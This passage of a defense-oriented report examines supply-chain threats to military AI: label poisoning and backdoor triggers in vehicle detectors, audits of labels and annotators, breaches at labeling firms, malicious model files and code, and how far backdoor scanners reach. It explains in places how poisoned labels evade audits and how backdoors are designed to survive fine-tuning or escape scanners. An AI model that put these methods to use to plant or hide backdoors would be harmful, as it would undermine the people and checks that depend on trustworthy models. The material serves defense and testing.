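Percentages also mislead when datasets differ greatly in size. Forty percent of TNO's collection is 582 images, far fewer than the 1,500 labels changed in CIFAR-10 or the 1,779 images relabeled by Zhao and colleagues. A model may need a certain number of examples to learn a trigger, in which case an attacker would have to poison a larger share of a small dataset. This is a hypothesis, and size can't explain everything. At a 30% poisoning rate, the original version of the patch attack succeeded 75.7%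 of the time on a collection of about 10,000 images but 48.5% of the time on one of 328,000.

The umbrella experiment is more worrying for a program that outsources its image labeling. Zhao and colleagues went through 118,287 training images, found 1,779 with a person under an umbrella, and either relabeled the person "stop sign" or deleted the person's box. They filmed nine videos with a phone in different lighting and from different distances and angles. The detectors made the intended mistake in over 95% of triggered frames on average. The attack became reliable once the share of changed images passed about 0.9%. Selecting the images took no heavy computing because the positions of the boxes already show which person is under which umbrella.

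Unlike FLIP, this attack needs an arrangement that is already common enough in the customer's data, because a labeler can't add images. The backdoor also fired by mistake in up to 3.9% of the frames without the trigger, depending on the detector and the type of attack, and a careful tester might notice that. For the vehicle detector, a comparable trigger could be a launcher parked next to a particular kind of support vehicle, which an army can arrange whenever it likes. But Zhao and colleagues filmed people at most 17 meters away, and a vehicle seen from an aircraft covers far fewer pixels.

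Defense programs can take the mechanisms from these studies but should not rely on the percentages. TNO's images show mostly large vehicles seen from the ground, and Liezenga and colleagues call for larger and more representative military datasets before anyone draws firm conclusions. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, whereas a military collection may contain a few hundred launchers among tens of thousands of other vehicles. In that collection, 3% of the labels could outnumber the launchers. It would be too reassuring for a threat model to state that an attacker must change 40% of the data. Stating that 3% gives near-certain success would assume a trigger and a level of knowledge that the attacker may not have.

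An attacker may not need a backdoor, since poisoning only the labels can also make a detector fail on ordinary images of one class. This failure is always visible, and thorough testing should reveal it, as TNO's researchers expect, provided the test images are labeled correctly.

### Agreement scores and hidden test items

The usual defense against bad labels is to have several workers label the same image and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement looks high when one class dominates, because people who always answer "truck" agree most of the time by luck. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

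κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which two workers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each worker uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be good even when a worker makes the errors that matter most. Suppose two workers label 1,000 vehicles, made up of 800 trucks, 150 tanks and 50 launchers. One labels all of them correctly, and the other calls every launcher a truck but labels the rest correctly. They agree on 95% of the vehicles. The agreement expected by chance is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.70, which gives a kappa of 0.83. Most reviewers would accept that score. As with label accuracy, the remedy is to calculate agreement for each class separately.

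Repeated labeling works well against a few malicious workers. Suppose three randomly chosen workers label each image, the majority decides, and 10% of the workforce is secretly cooperating. The chance that at least two of the three are conspirators is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, and the conspirators can't choose which images they will control. If they wanted to change 1,500 particular labels, as in FLIP, they would control about 42 of them. The customer has to buy every label three times to get this protection.

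The calculation assumes that the workers judge independently. Three workers will agree on the same wrong label if they all accept a tool's mistaken suggestion or all learned from the same poor instructions. A compromised firm can also assign two conspirators to every image that matters, or invent the agreement score.

Supervisors can catch some of this by mixing in hidden test images with known answers and checking how each worker labels them. A careless worker who mislabels 30% of images has less than a 0.1% chance of getting 20 test images right. But a saboteur who mislabels only launchers, which appear in 1% of images, has about an 82% chance of passing 20 randomly chosen ones. The test set therefore has to include plenty of the rare vehicles that an enemy would want to conceal. Supervisors also have to replace the test images regularly, because workers come to recognize images they have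 seen before.

If the labeling firm writes the test items, it knows the answers, and a compromised firm will pass the test. A customer can avoid this by mixing in images whose correct labels it already knows with those it sends out, then scoring the returned labels itself. It can also have another company relabel a random sample.

Both methods measure how often labels are wrong but cannot show whether the errors were deliberate. The 95% accuracy attributed to Enabled Intelligence would leave 5% of labels wrong. If someone had placed those errors deliberately, they would exceed the 3% that FLIP needed. A program that only checks for 95% accuracy therefore cannot tell whether the remaining errors are accidental or malicious.

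### Comparing each label with similar images

An audit can look for suspicious labels without paying anyone to label again. It uses an encoder, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers, or features, so that similar images get similar lists. If an image labeled "deer" sits among images labeled "truck", its label is probably wrong. Dey and Islam write the simplest version as

d(i) = (1/k) × Σⱼ 1[ỹⱼ ≠ ỹᵢ]

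The sum runs over the k images most similar to image i. ỹ is the label an image carries, right or wrong, and the bracket equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. With k = 20, an image whose label differs from those of 18 neighbors scores 0.9. A customer might delete every image that scores above 0.5, meaning that its label differs from those of most of its neighbors.

A second audit compares each image with the average of each class:

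p(i) = max over c of ⟨fᵢ, μ_c⟩ − ⟨fᵢ, μ_ỹᵢ⟩

In this formula, fᵢ is the image's features, μ_c is the average of the images labeled c, and the angle brackets denote similarity. The score is zero if the image fits its own label best and rises as another class fits better. False labels distort the averages, so Dey and Islam's preferred version recalculates each one after leaving out the 20% of images farthest from it.

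Their main experiment shows that the source of the features matters more than the choice of formula. They poisoned CIFAR-10 to make the model classify dogs as cats, then ran the neighbor audit on several sets of features. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that the audit scores a randomly chosen false label above a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.546 with features from the poisoned model itself and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public encoder that had never seen any of the labels.

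To test whether DINOv2 did better simply because it is a better encoder, Dey and Islam trained the first model's design again on correct labels, and the AUROC rose to 0.995. The poisoned labels, not the design, had therefore spoiled the features. A model trained to call certain dogs cats learns to place them among the cats, where their labels look normal. A prime contractor that looks for bad labels with the model it has just trained on them will therefore find very little.

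Dey and Islam also removed the suspicious images, retrained, and attacked again. In the truck case, the class-average audit deleted about 6% of the images and cut attack success from 99.7% to 0.2%. In the harder dog case, it cut success from 94.7% to 24.3%. A clean model also mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, so the attack didn't cause all of the remaining 24.3%. SPECTRE, an older defense that searches the poisoned model's own features, deleted 20% of the images in the dog case and left attack success at 51.3%.

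However, a high detection score did not guarantee a safer model. In the dog case, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit, 0.959 against 0.951. But when each method deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate was 67.3% after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average audit. AUROC reflects the ranking of all 50,000 images, but a customer deletes only those at the top, where Confident Learning had placed far fewer of the false labels. A vendor that reports only an audit's AUROC has therefore not shown that the audit protects the model.

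The best audit, the class-average audit, was also the easiest to evade for an attacker who knew about it. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose false labels that would score low on this audit, it caught only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbor audit caught 58.5% of the same labels. At the same level of stealth, the attacker found 579 usable false labels against the class-average audit and 5 against the neighbor audit.

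Avoiding the audit took away most of the backdoor's strength, however, so the audit has some value even when it catches almost nothing. In another dog test, the adapted attacks succeeded only 14% to 24% of the time after the customer deleted the most suspicious 5% of images, and only four or five percentage points more often when the customer deleted nothing. Dey and Islam caution that their attacker could have been more capable, because it chose which labels to change but did not redesign the whole attack around the audit.

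The neighbor audit also gives a rough way to predict which pairs of classes it will fail to protect. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class could take another class's label without most of their neighbors disagreeing. The count was zero for trucks labeled as deer and 265 for dogs labeled as cats. The audit removed the attack in the truck case and left about a quarter of it in the dog case and in two others with nonzero counts. Dey and Islam trained models for only one pair with a count of zero, so the evidence for this rule is thin. Still, a program with a trusted set of labels could run the same count for launchers and trucks.

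The audit adds only about 8% to the time needed to train the CIFAR-10 model once. It is unclear whether it would work on military images, because DINOv2 already recognizes CIFAR-10's everyday objects very well, and Dey and Islam warn that satellite images may not form such clear groups. The audit could check the contents of each labeled box in the vehicle detector's dataset, but it would miss vehicles whose boxes a labeler had deleted. Deleting suspicious images also risks removing rare vehicles from the dataset if those are the ones that look unusual. Sending the images to a second labeler would be safer, though Dey and Islam tested only deletion.

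Other tools catch different attacks. Liezenga and colleagues' detection method looks for patches in the images and did well on their military dataset, with an AUROC of 0.941. It does not check labels, so it can't find label-only poisoning. Zeng and colleagues' method distorts each image sent to the finished detector in many ways, repairs the copies, and keeps only the detections that recur. This reduced attack success to 1.5% in one test. The method relies on the trigger being more fragile than the real objects, so a trigger made of real objects, like the umbrella, might survive equally well. Zeng and colleagues also note that research on defending detectors lags well behind research on defending models that only classify whole images.

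### What a labeler learns and what has leaked

A contractor that labels honestly still learns a lot about the customer. Besides the images and the list of vehicle names, it sees how the customer's requests change over time. A sudden request for thousands of launchers in snow suggests the customer's detector has been missing launchers in snow. Revised instructions show which vehicles the detector confuses. If the customer saves labor by sending the detector's draft boxes for correction, the contractor sees each mistake directly. An enemy who obtained a few months of such requests could choose paint, nets and parking places to exploit these weaknesses without altering any labels.

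Labeling companies confirmed two intrusions in March 2026. Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group had planted password-stealing code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. It disclosed in a Massachusetts breach notice that an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data. Mercor (2026) announced in June that its investigation was complete.

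The extent of the loss is less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. In April, Nolan described as unconfirmed the reports that customers' datasets and secret projects had leaked. According to the security news site teiss, Mercor later said the effect on customer data was limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that Meta had by then paused its work with the company.

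The other company was Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing firm. *Telus Digital data breach confirmed after ShinyHunters claims 1PB theft* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the company confirmed unauthorized access to a limited number of systems. The hackers claim they took nearly a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) of data. Telus Digital's business includes AI data services, as teiss' *TELUS Digital investigates cybersecurity breach as threat actors claim massive data theft* notes, but neither account establishes that the hackers took labeling data. The reports on the two breaches do not mention military data either.

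The LiteLLM breach was a common-cause compromise, in which one altered library exposed many companies at once. Vetting annotators would not have prevented it. Public accounts describe theft and give no sign that anyone changed a label. But a stolen password that lets an intruder read a labeling database may also let them edit it. The intruder could then alter labels as a compromised firm could, without recruiting anyone. After a breach, a customer should therefore ask what was taken and also compare its labels with copies made before the intrusion.

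Mercor's explanation for the limited damage also suggests having labelers work inside the customer's own system, so that an intruder at the labeling firm finds fewer images to steal and fewer labels to alter. This doesn't stop a worker from remembering a site or photographing the screen, because workers still see the images.

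## What can come in with a commercial or open pretrained model?

The prime contractor in the vehicle-detector example starts from a model that another company trained. The model usually arrives as a folder containing a weights file, some settings, a list of required software libraries, and sometimes a few Python programs. If the supplier hosts the model, the contractor gets no files and instead sends images or text to an address. An attacker can get in by four routes, and a check that works for one may be useless against the others.

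| Route | Access the attacker needs | Possible effect | Main checks | What the checks can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the model file | Ability to upload or replace the file | Control of the computer that loads it | Weight-only formats, file scanners, loading on an isolated machine | New attack methods |
| Model code or libraries that come with the weights | Control of that code or of a library | Control of the computer, or theft of training data | Reading the code, isolation, fixed versions | Tampering that resembles ordinary model code |
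| Hidden behavior in the weights | Influence over the training data, or control of the weights | Wrong output when the trigger appears | Backdoor scanners, tests before and after fine-tuning | Backdoors of a kind the scanner was not built for |
| Later changes by a host or supplier | Control of the supplier's account, servers or updates | Any of the above, after acceptance | A fixed local copy, repeated tests | Changes to a hosted model that ordinary test questions don't reveal |

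### Malicious code in the model file

A weights file can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python programmers often save models with pickle, a format that records the steps for rebuilding a model in memory, and Python carries out those steps when someone loads the file. Any step an attacker has added runs with all the permissions of the engineer who loaded the file. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. People were still finding malicious models there a year later.

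The attack takes little effort and no knowledge of machine learning. It harms the computer rather than the model's answers, but malware on the prime contractor's network could copy the aerial images or change the labels before training begins.

The usual remedy is a weight-only format such as SafeTensors, which stores the numbers and leaves nothing for Python to execute. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand NCSC's edition of joint guidance from eight countries, recommends such formats wherever possible because they rarely have significant downsides. However, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) points out that the customer must then get the network's design, any custom layers and the code that prepares the images separately, and still has to trust them.

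A flaw in the software that reads a file can also make a safe format unsafe. A flaw in Keras, a popular machine learning library, disclosed in early 2025, allowed a file in its supposedly safe format to run code even with safe mode on. According to Smith and Ingram, Keras also still loads files from older versions using the old, vulnerable method. A weight-only file can contain a backdoor as easily as any other file, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves.

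File scanners mostly look for patterns that someone has already identified as dangerous. After the Keras disclosure, one company gave Hugging Face new detection rules for the flaw, but Digregorio and colleagues note that other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later. Stricter tools can flag safe files as well. PickleBall, which limits what a pickle file may do while it loads, has a false-alarm rate above 20%.

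Digregorio and colleagues instead run the model and monitor what it does to the computer. Loading a model involves a narrow and predictable set of actions, so their monitor raises an alarm at anything else, such as an unexpected network connection. They tested it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study, and observed no missed attacks and no false alarms. The monitor detects only what happens while it is running, so a defense program would need to keep it on during fine-tuning and use as well as at delivery. It also doesn't check the model's predictions, so it would pass a detector that labels launchers as trucks.

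### Model code and libraries that come with the weights

Some models don't work with standard software because their designers invented a new component. The supplier includes Python code that defines the component, and the customer has to turn on a setting that lets this code run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted such models on five sharing platforms.

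| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All model repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The low percentages understate how often customers encounter custom code, because an obscure upload counts as much as a widely used model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face required custom code. A high percentage also does not mean that a platform is dangerous. OpenMMLab, which mainly offers models for object detection and other vision tasks, has custom code in every repository, but its maintainers review each contribution before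 accepting it.

These figures show exposure but are weak evidence of how many models are malicious. Siddiq and colleagues also ran tools that search code for weaknesses, and one flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Most of its findings were minor error-handling faults. A scanner for known malware matched 7% of the repositories, but 83% of those matches came from a signature for a 3D graphics file format.

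The platforms offer little protection against a supplier who writes malicious code. Of the five, only Hugging Face is documented to scan uploads automatically, and its scanners mainly examine saved model files rather than the accompanying programs. None of the platforms isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer. Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirms an organization's identity but does not mean anyone has audited its code. Siddiq and colleagues also found that some developers thought the setting only allowed the software to read a model's description.

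Li and colleagues showed that malicious model code can make a language model memorize secrets, such as passwords, from a customer's fine-tuning data, even if the customer's computers have no outside connection. Someone who can query the finished model can then recover those secrets. If the model stays on a classified network, an attacker would need an accomplice with access. The risk is greater if a program fine-tunes on sensitive data and later shares the model with an ally or moves it to a less protected network.

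Malicious code can also come in through software libraries. In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. Smith and Ingram explain that the standard installer installed the public package instead of the genuine one, and that the malware collected user names and files from the affected machines. As in the LiteLLM breach, the victims had done nothing unusual.

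The prime can close off much of this route with little effort by choosing a vehicle detector that needs no custom code, since standard libraries already support many object detectors. If the program needs a model with custom code, an engineer can read the code, fix the version of every library, and run everything on an isolated machine. A quick reading is weak evidence of safety, because Li and colleagues report that their code evaded audits when disguised as an ordinary part of the model's design.

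### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

An attacker can put hidden behavior into a model by editing its weights directly. The attacker could be the supplier, an intruder on the supplier's network, or anyone who uploads an altered copy of an open model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes BadEdit, an attack that used only 15 clean text examples and a poisoned version of each. Its attack success rate was often close to 100% on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights.

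An outsider who can't access the weights can still publish documents on the web and hope that a developer trains on them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many documents such an attack would need. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish.

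The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. An increase of 50 in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, means visibly damaged text, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the attack. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. This supports the suggestion that TNO's small vehicle dataset made its poisoning percentages look high,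 although text models may differ from image detectors here.

Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger phrase, which is a long way from a military consequence. An enemy could put the phrase in documents it expected to lose, and a model that summarizes captured documents would then fail on those. Any reader would notice the gibberish, and an analyst would have to read the documents in person, so the attack would cause delay without hiding information. A backdoor that left one unit out of an otherwise sensible summary would be far more useful to an enemy, but Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behavior requires more poisoned training documents.

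They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Getting the documents into the training data looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which developers commonly use for training. Targeting a military is harder for an outsider, who has to guess which models will train on the documents, which of them a military will adopt, and what it will use them for.

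### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

A prime contractor that fine-tunes a pretrained model on its own images may overwrite some backdoors in the original weights but leave others working. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested this by planting backdoors in language models and then training the models on unrelated programming and arithmetic tasks. Simple backdoors kept less than 30% of their strength, and often none in larger models. A backdoor designed to last kept 99% to 100%, except when fine-tuning updated the whole model and used no data from the original task. Attack success then fell to 67%, but the model also got worse at that task.

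Other researchers have found that backdoors can partly or largely survive further training. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input and makes a language model reveal its confidential instructions. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written commands. The attack places the backdoor in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least.

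| Study | Type of model | What remained after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, simple backdoors | Language | Less than 30% of original strength |
| Same, backdoor designed to last | Language | 99–100% of original strength |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Language | About 40% attack success |
| *Inject Once Survive Later*, earlier method | Robot control | 32–39% attack success |
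| Same, new method | Robot control | 92–95% attack success in simulation, 80% on real-world tasks |

Performance on ordinary tasks gave little sign of the backdoors. The fine-tuned model in *MetaBackdoor* classified news articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor. The backdoored robot models completed 95.0% of their normal tasks, against 96.4% for standard ones.

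The robot result is the closest of these to a weapon because the model moves a machine. For the vehicle detector, attacks on vision encoders, the kind of model used in the label audits, are more relevant. Reese and colleagues cite BadEncoder, an encoder attack whose effects carry over to several later tasks. The attacker doesn't need to train the final detector, but would find it harder to choose a precise error, such as misidentifying a launcher as a truck, without knowing the program's list of vehicle names.

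Some backdoors appear only after fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attack on vision encoders that suppresses the backdoor before release, and the customer's fine-tuning then activates it. Compression can also activate a hidden backdoor, and Smith and Ingram cite experiments on this with object detectors and language models. A program that scans only the model it downloaded could miss both, so it should also scan the fine-tuned and compressed versions.

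### What backdoor scanners can find

The largest public test of backdoor scanning is TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Starting in 2020, its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted scanners, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. The scanners had full access to each model's weights but not to its training data, which is much like the access a customer has after downloading an open model.

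Reese and colleagues describe two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights without running it. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for a small change to the input that forces a particular answer. The change needed is usually smaller for a backdoored model than for a clean one, because the backdoored model has been trained to respond to a trigger. Weight analysis is faster but worked best on smaller models, while trigger inversion was arguably more successful overall.

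The final report gives most results as AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for label audits, but applied to whole models instead of labels. The best trigger-inversion results ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 in five rounds on image classifiers and were 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors. The best result was only 0.71 on models that look for malicious network traffic.

The object-detection results matter most for the vehicle detector. A scanner called ODSCAN classified 594 detectors, 290 of which had backdoors, with 94% average accuracy. Older scanners adapted from image classification reached 61%. ODSCAN needs the weights and a few clean images, and takes a few hundred seconds per model, whereas some older scanners took about 50 hours. It searches for patches, on the reasoning that physical triggers will usually be patches, so its accuracy may not carry over to something like the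 umbrella trigger.

Four teams scored a perfect 1.00 on language models in a 2024 round, but the test set had only 12 models, and every backdoor in it worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same four scanners on models with less reliable backdoors, scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors barely affected the scanners' performance. An attacker who accepts a less reliable backdoor may therefore be harder to catch, at least in some language models.

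False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to label any picture with grass in it "cow". Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. An enemy could exploit one, as with the mislabeled camouflage nets, so the alarm is useful for safety even though it is not evidence that a supplier did anything wrong.

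Test collections also contain a far higher share of backdoored models than a program is likely to meet. About half the models in TrojAI were backdoored, as were three quarters of the 288 object detectors in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026). Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of 10,000 candidate models have a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 94% of those and wrongly flags 6% of the clean ones. It would flag 94 backdoored models and 594 clean ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. A pass would be more informative, since only 6 of the 9,312 models that passed, or about 0.06%, would have a backdoor. However, a pass offers no such reassurance if the attacker used a backdoor the scanner can't recognize.

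Reported false-alarm rates for newer scanners vary widely, and most come from small tests. Microsoft built a scanner for language models that tries to extract memorized poisoned examples from the model and then searches them for a trigger. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers scans that may have no clean model for comparison. The method in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) monitors a model's answers while the model is in use.

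| Scanner | Access assumed | Detection | Clean cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model and its internal signals | 36 of 41 backdoored models | 0 of 13 models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights before and after fine-tuning, plus clean models for comparison | All backdoored models in the test | 2 of 6 models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
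| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, early development test | Weights, sometimes with a clean version | None of 3 backdoored models passed as clean | 5 of 5 models |
| *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* | The model's answers | 92.5% accuracy on one backdoored model | None |

Even the best of these results is uncertain, because a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 clean models in a row. The two false alarms in the second row came from clean models trained at a different speed from those used to set the alarm threshold. A customer could easily encounter this difference with an unfamiliar supplier.

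A false alarm can lower a model's accuracy if the customer responds by repairing it. The scanner in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) wrongly flagged 25% of clean models, and repairing them lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Two older repair methods that remove backdoors equally well lower the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average.

TrojAI scored repairs by how much of the backdoor they removed and how much accuracy they kept:

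fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate. A repair that removes the backdoor completely and leaves accuracy unchanged scores 1. The program's contest for language models used a general knowledge test in place of accuracy, and the best entry in a published snapshot scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. If other models are available, replacing a suspicious model is usually safer than repairing it.

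Attackers can also design backdoors to evade scanners. One of TrojAI's teams developed a training method called GRASP, which makes a backdoor respond less smoothly to small changes in the trigger, defeating the usual search for it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attempt to make a backdoored model look like a clean model whose weights have had random noise added. Scanning makes an attack harder, but it can't certify that a model is clean.

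### Changes after acceptance

A defense program can test one version of a model and later run another, because software often downloads the latest version unless an engineer specifies a fixed one. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker could take over a trusted developer's account and replace the files there, or alter the copy stored on a customer's computer. Unsafe downloads were the most frequent medium-severity warning in their scan of Hugging Face, with 3,803 cases.

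A program can guard a downloaded model against unapproved changes with little effort by keeping its own copy, recording the checksum at acceptance, and refusing to load anything else. Refusing every update would leave security flaws unrepaired, so the program should put each new version through the same checks as the first.

A customer using a hosted model has no model file to check for changes. The supplier can change the weights, the standing instructions or the filters around the model without changing the address the customer connects to. The supplier may mean no harm, but an intruder on its platform could make the same changes. The customer can send the same set of questions every week and compare the answers. This should reveal a broad change in behavior, but it won't reveal a new backdoor unless one of the questions happens to contain the trigger.

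Delivering a model to a classified network gives the government more control if the supplier must hand over each new version before anyone can use it. The test team can then repeat its checks, provided the contract allows enough time. New Zealand's NCSC also warns that a supplier's ownership can change, as Scale's did when Meta bought a stake in it. A new owner may gain influence over every later update without changing the version already in service.

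### Open and closed models as supply-chain choices

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The program can scan them, freeze them and run them on its own isolated machines. An enemy can study the same weights for weaknesses, which gives it close to white-box knowledge of the starting model.

A program may struggle to find out who shaped an open model, especially a modified copy. Siddiq and colleagues counted 3,405 new Hugging Face repositories with custom code in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 4,898 in April, when Meta and Alibaba released new models. They attribute much of the increase to people adapting these releases. TrojAI's planners considered an attacker who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and re-uploads it under a similar name. A program can largely avoid this by getting the model from its original developer.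 If it needs a modified copy, it should also obtain the original, because Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect when a scanner could compare the two.

A closed model comes from a company that keeps the weights to itself. The government has one supplier to question, hold to a contract and blame, but that supplier depends on many people the customer can't identify. It may train on the same public web pages as an open developer, and Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. Employees are also a risk. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. A closed supplier may be better placed to investigate such an incident, but the customer depends on the supplier to disclose it.

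Customers can test some closed models for backdoors without access to the weights, though most scanners require it. BAIT, a scanner from TrojAI, looks for a fixed sentence that a language model is unusually likely to complete. Its developers tested it on 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned themselves, and reported an average AUC of 0.98. It suits backdoors that produce a set phrase, but would probably miss one that only makes a model leave facts out.

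Being able to inspect an open model is more useful for the vehicle detector than for a large language model. Good scanners exist for models of the detector's size, and the prime can choose a well-known detector that needs no custom code, keep a fixed copy, and scan it again after fine-tuning. The language models in TrojAI had at most 9 billion parameters and those in Microsoft's test at most 14 billion, while some commercial models have hundreds of billions. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest models. At that size, the main security advantage of open weights is that nobody outside the program can change them after acceptance, while the main advantage of a closed supplier is that the government can demand answers from it.

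## Can data supplied by the government be taken as trusted?

A program can confirm that government-furnished data is what the government sent, but this doesn't make the data accurate. In the vehicle-detector example, the aerial photographs could be kept on a secure server from the day of the flight and still show plywood launchers that an enemy set up as decoys. Genuine photographs could also come with labels that an earlier contractor got wrong.

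### What hashes, signatures and records can establish

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on protecting such data (NSA, 2025). It recommends computing a cryptographic hash, a checksum that is very hard to forge, for each dataset. If the program office hashes every photograph after the flight, the prime contractor can detect a change to a single pixel months later.

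A hash does not show who changed a file. NSA therefore recommends that the owner sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. The history should go into an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones. If a contractor permanently crops or resizes an image, the result becomes a new entry with the change documented. Engineers should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database.

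These measures protect custody of the data as it passes from one holder to the next. They could expose an intruder who switched labels on the government's server, but they do not check a photograph against what was on the ground. The guidance states this limit for content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. They help people judge whether a file is authentic but cannot establish that its content is true.

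A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. NSA estimates that enough control to poison such a dataset costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the list included a hash of each original picture, a user could detect the swap. But if a government office downloads the replaced pictures and hashes them on arrival, every later check will pass even though the pictures are wrong.

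### Where false content can enter

An enemy can put false content into the photographs without access to the data pipeline. Armies have long built dummy vehicles to mislead observers, and if a dummy launcher fools the labeler, it enters the training data as a real one. Because launchers are rare in the dataset, a few dozen dummies could make up much of the class. The detector might then learn features that only the dummies have and miss real launchers.

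An enemy might create a trigger without access to a supplier by keeping a shape painted on the roofs of its ordinary trucks for a year. Correctly labeled photographs of those trucks could teach the detector that the shape means "truck", and the enemy could later paint it on launchers so that the detector mistakes them for trucks. This would work only if the program selected those photographs and the detector learned the shape instead of the rest of the truck. The experiments on vehicle detectors altered image files or labels, so they did not measure this method's success rate.

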